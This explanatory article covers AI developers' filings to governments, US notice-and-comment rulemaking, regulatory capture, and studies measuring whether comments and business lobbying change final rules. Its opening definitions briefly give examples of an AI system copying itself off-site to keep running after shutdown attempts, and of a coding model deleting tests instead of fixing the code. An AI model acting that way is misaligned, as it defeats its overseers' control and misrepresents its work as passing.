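# AI developers' policy submissions: what they say about safety and how far they shape the rules

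## What is a policy submission, and what must a government do with it?

A policy submission, or filing, is a written statement that an organisation or individual sends to a government or legislature to influence a policy under preparation. Governments working on rules for AI often ask for submissions, and AI developers respond, as do trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens. A filing may ask for a new legal duty, oppose one or propose wording. What the recipient must do with it depends on the procedure. Under one American procedure, a court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. In most procedures used for AI policy so far, officials can ignore a filing and the sender has no legal grounds to complain.

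Some filers, including OpenAI, are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some filings concern catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Such harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, such as a system copying itself to outside computers and continuing to run after its developer tries to shut it down. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a coding model that has to get a broken program through its tests is misaligned on that task if it deletes the tests instead of repairing the program.

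A safety-critical position is a request that government require developers to do something to reduce catastrophic risk. For example, a submission might propose that developers be required to test new models for biological-weapons knowledge before release. This counts whether a developer or an advocacy group proposes it. A request for public money for safety research does not count, because it would not require developers to do anything.

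### Notice-and-comment rulemaking

Congress often writes a statute in broad terms and leaves a federal agency to fill in the details through rules that have the force of law. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) cites a count of 3,410 new rules in 2015, about 30 for every law that Congress passed that year. Congress set out a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 to control how unelected officials make these rules.

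Notice-and-comment rulemaking begins with a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, requires the notice to cite the agency's legal authority and to give either the substance of the rule or a description of the issues. A vague outline would meet this requirement, but Yackee notes that agencies today often publish a complete draft. That gives anyone who later wants to measure influence a fixed text to compare with the final rule.

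Anyone may then submit written comments. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days and take most comments through the website Regulations.gov, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The proposal and comments go into a public file called the docket. The agency reviews the comments, revises its draft if it chooses, and publishes the final rule with a preamble that explains the rule and answers the comments. Only the rule is legally binding. In most cases it can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. Anyone harmed by the rule can usually sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step.

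The text of section 553 requires an agency only to consider the comments people send. Courts added the duty to respond, as Levin (2025) recounts in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. For decades, judges treated an agency's failure to answer a serious objection as a sign that it had not reasoned its way to its rule. Then, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court described responding as a procedural step in its own right, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The remark was an aside in a case about another issue, and Levin concedes that it overrides the most natural reading of the statute, but lower courts have followed it without apparent reluctance.

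To decide whether a comment is "significant", courts commonly ask whether it is relevant and whether accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or deep inside a long advocacy document. Beyond that, judges disagree. Levin describes two tax cases that depended on the same comment. A New York land conservancy had warned that one provision of a Treasury rule might discourage people from donating conservation rights over their land. One appeals court held that the Treasury had answered too cursorily. Another held that the comment needed no answer because it didn't make clear how its general concern related to the provision. If the second court was right, an agency would have a weaker legal duty to answer a filing that expresses broad concern about AI catastrophe than one that objects to a particular clause and gives reasons.

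Even a win on this ground is narrow. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned a federal plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had designed the plan for 23 states and chosen the controls that would be most cost-effective with all of them taking part. Commenters warned that different controls might be the most cost-effective if some states dropped out. Twelve eventually did, and they accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions the EPA had planned to address. The agency had added a clause keeping the plan in force for the remaining states, without explaining why the same controls would still make sense for them. By five votes to four, the Court suspended enforcement against the challengers while their case continued, because they were likely to show that the EPA had given no reasoned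 response. The majority wanted an explanation from the agency and did not choose different controls for it. Justice Barrett, in dissent, found only one comment in a large file that had raised the point, and thought even that one ambiguous.

So an agency can lawfully reject a comment after reading and answering it. Yackee writes that the law gives the public a right to participate in rulemaking but not a right to influence it. This is true however many comments an agency receives. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), it received 22 million comments, millions of them fraudulent or computer-generated. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's panel discussion *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, the administrative-law specialist Reeve Bull said that the public tends to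 think of a comment as a vote, while agencies value it mainly for the information it contains.

### Requests, guidance, bills and European drafts

Most AI filings have gone to processes where these duties are weaker or absent. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collects 40 federal dockets on AI that had led to some government response. Its examples of a response are guidance documents, white papers and reports.

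A request for information (RFI) is an agency's open call for views. It proposes no rule, so it does not trigger the duties that section 553 attaches to a proposal. The agency may use the replies in a later policy or drop them, and the Act does not require it to answer them. The White House's 2025 request for views on its AI Action Plan was an RFI. Replies may also go unpublished. Tran and colleagues had to use the Freedom of Information Act to get 146 comments that had not appeared publicly. A developer that wants a right to an answer must file again if the agency later proposes a rule.

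Guidance sets out how an agency reads the law or intends to use its powers, and section 553 exempts it from notice and comment. In *Perez*, for example, the Department of Labor had advised in 2006, in response to a request from a mortgage bankers' association, that mortgage-loan officers fell under an exemption from federal wage and hours law. Four years later it reversed itself without notice or comment. The association sued, and the Supreme Court held that the department did not have to provide either. Such interpretations, however, lack the force of law. Agencies may still invite comments on draft guidance, and a government-wide bulletin of 2007, which Levin cites, directed them to do so for guidance of large economic effect and to post their responses. Where no such instruction applies, the agency owes the sender only what it has promised.

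The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover letters to legislators. Its definition of "agency" excludes Congress, as the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, explains in its guide to the Act. State legislatures are also excluded because the Act covers only federal authorities. A lawmaker may copy a developer's wording into a bill or ignore the letter, and need not explain either choice. This is awkward for researchers, who can usually compare a bill's amended versions but may find no written response to the letters, since legislatures don't have to produce one.

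European procedure puts more weight on consultation. The Treaty on European Union requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consult broadly with the parties concerned. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite developers to help draw up codes of practice. Neither provision entitles a developer to a reasoned reply to each suggestion, but the drafters of the code of practice for general-purpose AI published successive drafts, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

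### From filing to influence

Suppose an agency proposes that developers report serious AI incidents within 24 hours, and one developer files a letter asking for 72. The developer has then taken part in the process. If the final rule's preamble discusses the letter, the agency has acknowledged it. If the rule allows 72 hours, the text has changed as the developer asked. Whether the developer caused the change depends on what the agency would have written without the letter.

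Evidence for one of these steps is weak evidence for the next. An agency that might be sued has good reason to cite comments it rejects, because it can use the citations to show a court that it considered them. Tran and colleagues report that one researcher, Love, gives this explanation for citations that lead to no change in the binding text.

A change in the text can also be misleading evidence of a commenter's influence. Several commenters may have asked for the same change, the agency may have reconsidered on its own, or the White House may have intervened. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before the agency publishes them, at both the proposed and the final stage. Yackee reports that, in data from 2005 to 2011, the content of rules that drew lobbying during this review changed by 18 percent on average in the final round alone. A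 researcher who compared only the published proposal with the published rule could easily credit those edits to the comments.

A researcher could also make the opposite error and miss influence that a developer did have. Officials consult widely before they publish a proposal, and Levin notes that the general public cannot join at this stage. A developer that persuaded officials then would find its wishes already in the draft and might file only a friendly letter, so the text would not change even though the developer had greatly influenced it. With an RFI, there is usually no draft to compare against, so a researcher can check whether the eventual policy matches what a developer asked for but not whether the text changed after the developer's submission.

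### Regulatory capture and information capture

Critics often call it regulatory capture when a policy ends up close to what an industry wanted. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves the term for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. According to the book, anyone who alleges capture should offer a model of the public interest specific enough for others to challenge. They should also show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

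A match between a rule and a group's wishes provides none of this by itself, as Daniel Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book. Several generations of researchers have found that agency decisions correlate with what regulated firms wanted, but few could rule out other explanations. The regulator may have been representing firms as it would any other constituency, it may have had sound reasons to give some features of an industry more weight, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing.

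Carpenter and Moss give an example of how loosely people have handled evidence of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railroads' regulator, because he expected the commission to lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only a prediction by an interested observer. Similarly, a developer's filing shows what the company wanted but not what the government did about it.

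This standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead researchers to miss real cases. The public-interest part is especially difficult in AI policy, because people disagree about how large the catastrophic risks are and therefore about what the public needs. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes can serve as a measure of the public interest, but this helps little where Congress has not passed one. Capture also comes in degrees. An industry can weaken a rule that still leaves the public better off than no rule would. Carpenter and Moss allow that activists who value safety more than the public does could capture a regulator too. The term also warrants some suspicion, since Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues that groups who lose a regulatory fight apply it differently from groups who win.

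Information capture, a narrower idea that Tran and colleagues take from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, means gaining control of a decision through the volume or technical difficulty of the information one supplies. The duty to answer comments makes this easier, because each significant point takes agency staff time and leaving one unanswered creates a legal risk. An RFI involves no such duty, so volume should give a submitter less influence there. But regulators need technical knowledge whether or not the law obliges them to reply, and Tran and colleagues note that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce it.

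## Do comments change final rules, and how can researchers tell?

Comments sometimes change final rules, but it is hard to say how often because researchers have counted different things. Those who count how many of the requests in comments the agency granted tend to find a fair amount of influence, while those who start from the changes in a rule and look for comments that prompted them find much less.

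### Matching requests with outcomes

*When Will They Listen?* (Shapiro 2013) reviews the early research, much of which found little evidence that comments change rules. Marissa Golden studied 11 rules from three agencies in 1998, and William West studied 42 rules in 2004. Both read the agencies' preambles and interviewed officials but did not analyse individual comments, so their findings depend heavily on how candid officials were about their own decisions. Golden found that comments were unlikely to lead to significant changes, though agencies did seem to make changes when commenters agreed that one was needed. West found significant changes in only 16 of the 42 rules and could not establish that comments had caused even those.

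In *Sweet-talking the fourth branch*, Yackee (2006) analysed 1,444 comments from interest groups on 40 rules and concluded that groups who comment can often move policy closer to what they want. However, the rules had attracted little public attention, and Shapiro notes Yackee's own warning that the result might not hold for more prominent rules.

Research of this type compares what a commenter wanted with what the agency did. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* describes one way to do this for a later sample of transportation rules. Coders gave each commenter a score of +1 for wanting more government involvement than the agency contemplated in its first document, 0 for wanting about the same and −1 for wanting less. They scored the agency's next document on the same scale. If the two scores matched, the commenter had got the shift it wanted.

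This method is easy to apply but crude. A company that asked for ten exemptions and got one scores the same as a company that got all ten. The method also credits everyone on the winning side with a success, including people whose letters made no difference. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, partly avoids the second problem by coding whether each lobbying coalition got what it sought, so that twenty allied letters don't count as twenty victories.

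Shapiro analyzed comments by issue, a finer unit. Agencies group comments by issue in their preambles, and two research assistants recorded what commenters wanted on each issue and how the agency replied. The 12 rules, published between late 2008 and 2011, all had large economic effects and drew an average of 1,126 comments each. They yielded 708 issues.

Agencies agreed with commenters on 42 percent of the issues. Shapiro's abstract gives this as the share of issues on which agencies changed the rule, but the body of the paper shows that they made no change on 9 percent of the issues where they agreed, because the proposal already covered the point or a statute forbade the change. They therefore changed the rule on about 38 percent of all the issues. Many of these changes only clarified the rule. Agencies agreed with 54 percent of requests for clarification, compared with 38 percent of requests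 for a substantive change. They agreed slightly more often with requests for looser rules than with requests for stricter ones (41 against 35 percent), but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Shapiro's figures have a weakness because they rely on the preambles, which agencies write. An agency that wants to look responsive can list each small point it accepted and group its large refusals together. Shapiro also left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because coding them would have taken too long, and concedes that these were arguably among the most high-profile.

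### Counting citations

A quicker way to use preambles is to count how often an agency cites a comment. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) did this for letters that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to others, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. This is good evidence about which letters the SEC engages with, but it doesn't show whether those letters changed anything.

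According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) tracked the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two thirds of comment citations came with no responsive change. Counting every citation as a success would therefore have overstated influence about threefold.

The duty to respond helps to explain this. In Shapiro's data, agencies used an average of 552 words to reject a challenge to their legal authority and 207 words for other rejections, though a few very long replies account for the difference. Yet agencies agreed with only 14 percent of the legal objections. They also wrote longer replies to issues that several commenters raised than to issues that only one raised, but were no more likely to agree with them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports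 a similar pattern at the EPA, which responded to most comments procedurally but did not change the substance of its rules in response to mass campaigns.

A citation is better evidence of influence when the rule also changed in the way the cited letter asked. In *Comments That Count*, Du (2026) found that in corporate governance rules, the SEC was more likely to cite letters from public companies and to make material changes that matched their positions, particularly when the letters favoured management. When the SEC cited a company's letter in a change that favoured management, the company's shares fell abnormally after the final rule came out. Du takes this as a sign that managers had protected themselves at their shareholders' expense. The fall also suggests that investors thought the changes mattered and hadn't fully expected them.

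Comments may affect an agency's reasoning as well as its rules. In *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, Desmarais, Hird and Costa (2019) found some evidence that comments influenced the science the EPA used for its air-pollution standards, and that this influence differed by type of commenter. A researcher who compared only the duties in the proposed and final rules would miss this influence.

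### Following individual obligations

A long rule can contain hundreds of separate duties, bans and permissions, and a commenter may care about only two or three. Some researchers therefore trace each of these provisions from the proposal to the final rule.

Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* uses software to find sentences such as "the operator must inspect the equipment" and split them into actor, word of command or permission, action and object. It compares 954 pairs of proposed and final rules from 2016 to 2026 and finds that 32 percent of proposed obligations reappeared in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and 2,050 came back modified, while agencies added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposals. The survival rate was about 57 percent at the Treasury and 19 percent at the Interior Department. Leahey concludes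 that rulemaking works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing.

Some of this remarkable amount of change may be only rewording, because the software tracks wording and cannot detect whether the meaning has changed, as Leahey acknowledges. If an agency rewrites a paragraph but leaves companies with the same duties, those duties can appear as both deleted and added. Leahey also did not match the changes with comments, so the results don't show how many of the changes anyone had requested.

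Fan and Yao analysed 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favouring rulemakings that had drawn a lot of attention. They used a language model to check the list of obligations and to judge whether a given comment addressed a given obligation. When they coded samples blind, their results closely matched the model's on both tasks. Twenty-nine of the rulemakings yielded usable obligations, 12,243 in total.

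Commenters addressed only 684 of these obligations, or 5.6 percent, while the EPA revised about half of all obligations. Even if the EPA revised all 684, nearly nine in ten of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter in the data had addressed. Fan and Yao suggest that most revisions result from other factors, such as White House review, internal technical work, deadlines and litigation.

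Of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, 69.0 percent changed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. But some rulemakings may both attract more comments and change more. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. Attention from commenters might therefore have made no difference, or it might have nearly tripled the odds.

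Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those that had at least one supporter. If the agency responded mainly to objections, one would expect opposed obligations to be revised more often. The comparison is loose because an obligation with both opponents and supporters counts in both groups.

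Fan and Yao's software classed only 1.6 percent of obligations as dropped, which is hard to reconcile with Leahey's finding that most disappear. Fan and Yao studied one agency, the EPA, while Leahey studied many, but their matching rules also differ, and the results are very sensitive to those rules. When Fan and Yao required a surviving obligation to stay in the same numbered section, the share they counted as substantively modified rose from 27 to 62 percent, because the EPA often renumbers provisions it keeps.

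Similar wording is also a poor sign that a duty has stayed the same. For example, changing a reporting deadline from 24 hours to 72 barely alters the sentence but gives a company three times as long to report. Fan and Yao reread 116 revised obligations that had attracted many comments and asked whether a company would have to behave differently under the final text. The software had classed 58 of the obligations as light edits, but only 15 remained in that category after the rereading.

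Organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of those 15 light edits, but on only 57 of the 100 obligations that had changed in substance. This could mean organisations had less influence than individuals did, but Fan and Yao don't conclude this because they could not establish the pattern within single rulemakings and had to guess from comment titles which comments came from organisations.

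Fan and Yao's main result probably overstates the share of revisions that nobody requested, by an unknown amount. More than half of all EPA comments in the full collection consist only of an attachment, but Fan and Yao analysed just 1,634 of these, alongside 68,441 comments with ordinary text. Many organisations comment by attachment, so this gap matters for anyone interested in company filings. If a trade association requested a revision in a PDF outside the sample and nobody else mentioned it, they would count that revision as one no commenter had addressed. They also did not measure how many relevant comments their matching missed.

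### An invented example: one rule, ten obligations

Suppose that an agency proposes a rule with ten obligations for frontier developers. Only one developer comments, and it makes four requests:

- Obligation 1 requires developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours. The developer asks for 72, and the agency changes the number.
- Obligation 2 requires them to keep records of safety tests. The developer asks whether this includes rough drafts. The agency explains in the preamble that it doesn't, and leaves the rule's text alone.
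- Obligation 3 requires an outside audit every year. The developer asks the agency to delete it, and the agency refuses.
- Obligation 4 requires tests for biological-weapons knowledge before release. The developer asks the agency to make them voluntary, and the agency refuses.

The preamble cites the developer's letter on all four points. After White House review, the agency also rewrites obligations 5, 6 and 7 in quite different words, making each slightly less demanding. It leaves the last three unchanged.

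| What a researcher counts | Result | Influence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule moved in the developer's general direction | It did | Complete success |
| Requests that the preamble cites | 4 of 4 | Very high |
| Requests that the agency agreed with | 2 of 4 | Moderate |
| Citations with a matching change in binding text | 1 of 4 | Low |
| Revisions to obligations with and without a comment | 1 of 4 with, 3 of 6 without | None |
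| Obligations that survive in recognisable wording | 7 of 10 | Cannot say |

The counts in the table are correct, but they don't show that the developer caused even the change to 72 hours. Agency staff may have already chosen that figure to match another reporting rule. The counts also give every request equal weight. If the audit would cost the developer a hundred times as much as the shorter deadline, the developer didn't get the change it most wanted, even though the agency agreed with half of its requests.

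### Influence outside the comment period

Much lobbying happens before agencies publish a proposal for comment. Yackee's study of transportation rules examined ex parte contacts, private conversations with officials that do not go on the public record. Many departments largely block these contacts after publishing a proposal, but no similar restrictions apply while officials are drafting it.

Yackee studied 19 rules, from seven agencies, that had each begun with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency sets out its early thinking and asks for views. Yackee's team telephoned people who had answered these notices, and 133 agreed to take part. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contacts, 49 said they had also spoken or written to officials privately. With some other political factors held constant, a private contact raised the estimated chance that the agency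 would move in the person's preferred direction from 58 to 82 percent. People with private contacts were also more likely to have given officials data or draft wording. Of these people, 39 percent came from government, mostly state transportation departments, and 31 percent came from businesses.

This doesn't prove that the conversations caused the shifts, since officials may prefer to talk to people they already agree with. The sample is also unusual, because most rules begin without an advance notice. But if the conversations had an effect, they may also have limited what later commenters could achieve, because Yackee notes that courts often criticize final rules that go beyond the proposal's scope.

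An agency may even respond to a company that has said nothing. If officials expect a lawsuit over a 24-hour deadline, they may propose 72 hours from the start, and developers then get what they want without a comment or a change in the text. Shapiro raises the opposite possibility, that agencies propose more than they want so that they can appear responsive when they scale the rule back. In that case, the comments seem to have changed the rule, even though the agency had intended the final version all along.

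Commenters can also bargain by asking for more than they need. A developer that would be content with 72 hours might ask for 120. If the agency settles on 72, a coder who counts only full agreement as success will record a failure, even though the developer got everything it needed. Researchers can rarely correct for this, because the filing may be their only evidence of what the developer wanted.

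Most measures leave out rules that agencies never issue. This is perhaps their most serious omission, since a company that wants no rule at all has its greatest success when none is issued. Fan and Yao and Leahey paired proposals with final rules, so their data could not include a rule that lobbying had stopped. Shapiro recognised the same gap. An agency that accepts that it has no legal authority for a rule will withdraw the proposal, so no final preamble will record that the commenter won. This may partly explain why legal objections seem to do so badly. Yackee's sample did include withdrawn rules, 7 of the 19, and the link between private contacts and success was stronger for these than for finished rules (41 percentage points against 18). Yackee calls this only suggestive, since the estimate for withdrawn rules is based on 41 people.

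Researchers can separate some of these influences if they can obtain intermediate drafts. Haeder and Yackee did so for White House review. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare the drafts that agencies sent for review with the rules that came out, then checked whether the changes correlated with lobbying meetings. Both texts date from after the comment period, so the comparison excludes any changes the agency had already made in response to comments.

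### Do the newer studies contradict the older ones?

Love, like Fan and Yao, is more sceptical that comments change final rules than Yackee was in 2006 or Shapiro in 2013. But scepticism hasn't grown steadily, since Golden and West were sceptical earlier and Du found influence in 2026. The researchers differ mostly because they counted different things.

Shapiro and Love, for example, report similar numbers, though their findings sound far apart. Agencies changed something on about 38 percent of the issues in Shapiro's data, and about a third of the citations in Love's came with a change in binding text. Shapiro presented the result as a sign that agencies listen more than critics had supposed, while Love's figure reads as a sign that they mostly don't listen. The samples and units differ, so the similarity may be partly luck, but the findings don't contradict each other.

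The gap between Yackee's 2006 study and Fan and Yao comes mostly from where each starts. Yackee started with comments and asked whether policy moved toward them, while Fan and Yao started with obligations and asked whether comments accompanied the changes. Fan and Yao's own data give very different answers depending on the starting point, so comments could often succeed and still account for very little of how a rule changes. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, but those obligations made up less than 2 percent of everything it revised.

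Libgober and Rashin note in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (2023) that corporations and interest groups can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on professionally written comments, believing they may win concessions. This spending is only weak evidence that comments change rules, because a comment also helps a company preserve its right to challenge the rule in court, which may be worth the money even if the agency concedes nothing.

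The findings still partly conflict. Yackee found that commenters regularly pulled rules toward their own preferences. If so, opposition and support should have affected the EPA's obligations differently, but Fan and Yao could not detect a difference. The conflict might come from the rules each study covered. Yackee studied obscure rules, where an agency may receive only a few informed letters, while Fan and Yao favoured dockets that had drawn a lot of attention. But Shapiro found that agencies often changed major rules too, so public attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would help to know the direction of each change, since Fan and Yao counted an obligation as revised whether the EPA had tightened it to please supporters or loosened it to satisfy opponents.

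## Does business get more of what it asks for than others do?

Business wins more changes in US rulemaking than other groups do, in large part because it asks for more. Several studies find that agencies also grant a larger share of business's requests than of other groups' requests. This second advantage is harder to measure, and some researchers have looked for it without finding it.

### Filing more and winning more often

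Business can win more often than other groups because it files more comments (unequal participation) or because it gets more of what it asks for per comment (unequal influence). Counting wins doesn't separate the two effects.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) covers a sample of federal rules on which business submitted about 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups, such as environmental organisations, submitted 6 percent. These shares come from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011). Suppose an agency receives 100 comments in the same proportions, each making one request, and grants 30 percent of each side's requests. Business then has about 17 requests granted and public interest groups about two, although the agency has favoured neither side.

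Now suppose the agency grants 40 percent of business requests and 20 percent of public interest requests:

| | Business | Public interest groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments filed | 57 | 6 | 9.5 to 1 |
| Wins if both succeed 30% of the time | 17 | 2 | 9.5 to 1 |
| Wins if business succeeds 40% of the time and the others 20% | 23 | 1 | 19 to 1 |

The ratio of wins is the ratio of comments multiplied by the ratio of success rates. (The table rounds the wins but not the ratios.) An even-handed agency would still have produced a ratio of 9.5 to 1 from the difference in comments alone, so favouritism could not explain all of the gap between 23 wins and 1.

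The remedy also depends on why the gap exists. If business gets more because it submits more comments, helping other groups to write comments would narrow the gap. If its comments succeed more often, extra comments from other groups would help less, and the agency would have to change how it weighs the comments it receives.

The calculation assumes that an agency's response to one comment doesn't depend on who else has written, which is doubtful. Yackee and Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Unequal participation may therefore itself give business more influence, perhaps because an agency takes a point more seriously when many companies make it and few people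 contradict them.

Their result contrasted with earlier work, including Golden's 1998 study, which had found no undue business influence. Wagner and colleagues describe the rules it was based on as having low public salience, and put the average at about 42 comments per rule.

### Air pollution rules

Wagner and colleagues followed 90 EPA rules, issued between 1994 and 2009, that limit toxic air pollution from industrial plants. Each rule covers one type of industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The researchers chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, bribes and job offers from industry. If its rules still favored industry, the rulemaking process itself would be the more likely cause.

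Industry participated far more than public interest groups. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA logged an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. During the comment period, industry filed about 35 comments per rule and public interest groups filed 2.4. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

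The EPA also rejected more than half of the requests to strengthen a rule, but only about a third of the requests to weaken one. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. About 83 percent of the changes weakened the rule.

These averages imply that each rule drew about 16 requests to weaken it and 6 to strengthen it, of which the EPA granted about 11 and 2. If the EPA had granted both kinds at the overall rate of 59 percent, it would have made about 10 weakening changes and 3 strengthening ones. By this rough estimate, most of the tilt toward weaker rules came from the larger number of requests to weaken them, and a small part came from the EPA's greater readiness to grant those requests.

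Even that small addition is uncertain. The law students who coded the changes often disagreed. Their reliability score on one measure, the number of changes that favoured public interest groups, was 0.36, below Wagner and colleagues' target of 0.75. They could not separate large changes from small ones. They also assumed that every request to weaken a rule came from industry, because the EPA's preambles generally didn't name the industry commenters.

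Wagner and colleagues point out that rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. This doesn't establish that industry comments caused the changes, because weakening changes also rose with the number of public interest comments, and nobody would conclude that environmental groups were persuading the EPA to relax its limits. Their explanation is that the two kinds of comment rise together. Some rules have more in them to argue about, and these attract more comments of every kind and undergo more changes.

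### Lobbying during White House review

In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) not only compared drafts using software, as described earlier, but also recorded which groups met White House officials during the review. Of the 1,526 final rules the White House reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011, only 126 drew any lobbying, and the main analysis covers 119 of these.

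Each additional meeting that only industry groups attended was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change in the rule's text. For meetings that only public interest groups attended, the estimate was larger, at 5.0 points, but very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 11. Haeder and Yackee conclude that public interest groups do not appear to have the same kind of influence at this stage. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate is too imprecise to show whether public interest meetings were also associated with more change.

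The software also measured how much of the text changed, not whether it changed as the lobbyists wanted. Haeder and Yackee read two cases closely to check this. In one, a drug-industry group asked to delay a rule affecting a common asthma drug, and the final rule moved the date back by a year. In the other, the main lobbyist was a union of administrative law judges, who decide disputes over social security benefits. Its members had objected to limits on their discretion. The final rule dropped a minimum yearly caseload and turned a mandatory scheduling programme into a three-year pilot. So at least one group from outside business seems to have done very well.

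### Public companies at the SEC

The most direct evidence of unequal influence comes from Du's study of 6,621 letters on 25 SEC corporate governance rules. Du found 49 material changes between the proposed and final rules and checked which letters the SEC cited when it explained each one. A letter gained a point for each change in its favour and lost a point for each change against it. Letters from public companies scored 0.35 points higher than letters from academics, the comparison group. This is a large difference because most letters scored at or near zero.

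The gap remained when Du compared letters of similar length and quality, with quality scored by a language model. It was wider for rules that would constrain managers more. Trade associations did less well. The SEC cited them more often than academics, but its rule changes did not favour them significantly more. The same was true of labour unions and institutional investors, such as pension funds.

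Du does not claim that the letters caused the changes, because companies may also have met officials privately. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms, large investors and professional associations are more likely than others to see their preferences in the SEC's published text, but does not treat this as proof of regulatory capture.

### Wealth among commenters

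"Business" covers both a village bank and JPMorgan, so Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) measured wealth directly in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*. They collected all 264,709 comments on 239 rulemakings under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis, and identified over 6,000 organisations among the commenters.

Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, even among organisations of the same type. Credit unions that commented had average assets of $675 million, against $183 million for those that did not. The profit motive also seemed to matter. About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of other non-profits.

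Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposed rule. Among banks and other companies, wealthier commenters scored higher, but the pattern was less clear among non-profits. Non-profits with more volunteers did no better than those with fewer.

This measure can mislead because Carpenter and colleagues counted matches in the preamble as well as in the binding text. An agency that quoted a bank's argument at length in order to reject it could therefore raise the bank's score. They checked the highest-scoring comments by hand and found that the agency had engaged seriously with each one and had often changed the policy. This check supports the measure for those comments but is weaker evidence for the thousands that scored lower.

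Earlier studies of the SEC also had mixed results on wealth. Carpenter and colleagues cite one by Ban and You, who found in 2019 that an organisation's lobbying resources seemed to affect whether the SEC named it in a preamble. They also cite Steven Rashin, one of their co-authors, who in 2020 examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found that resources did not appear to correlate with whether a commenter secured changes. These findings are compatible, because money may get a group acknowledged without getting it what it wants. But Rashin's result is hard to reconcile with the Dodd-Frank result, unless wealth mattered at the other six agencies in the data and not at the SEC, or the preamble matches account for the difference.

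Rich and poor firms can also want opposite things. Dodd-Frank led the Federal Reserve to limit the fees that large banks charge shops for debit card payments. Small banks were exempt, but they feared that card networks would apply the lower fee to everyone, so their trade association asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates. The Federal Reserve refused. While drafting the rule, its officials had held individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but with no small banks. Carpenter and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the refusal. A study that grouped all banks together would have recorded this as business lobbying and missed the conflict between large and small banks.

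### Why might wealthier groups succeed more often?

Businesses may get more of what they ask for because they write better comments. Carpenter and colleagues found that each legal citation in a letter was associated with about 14 more matching words in the final rule. Among publicly traded companies, technical and legal language accounted for much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and spending on lobbyists accounted for very little. If this explanation is right, money helps mainly by paying for lawyers and analysts, and a poorer group with the same help could do as well.

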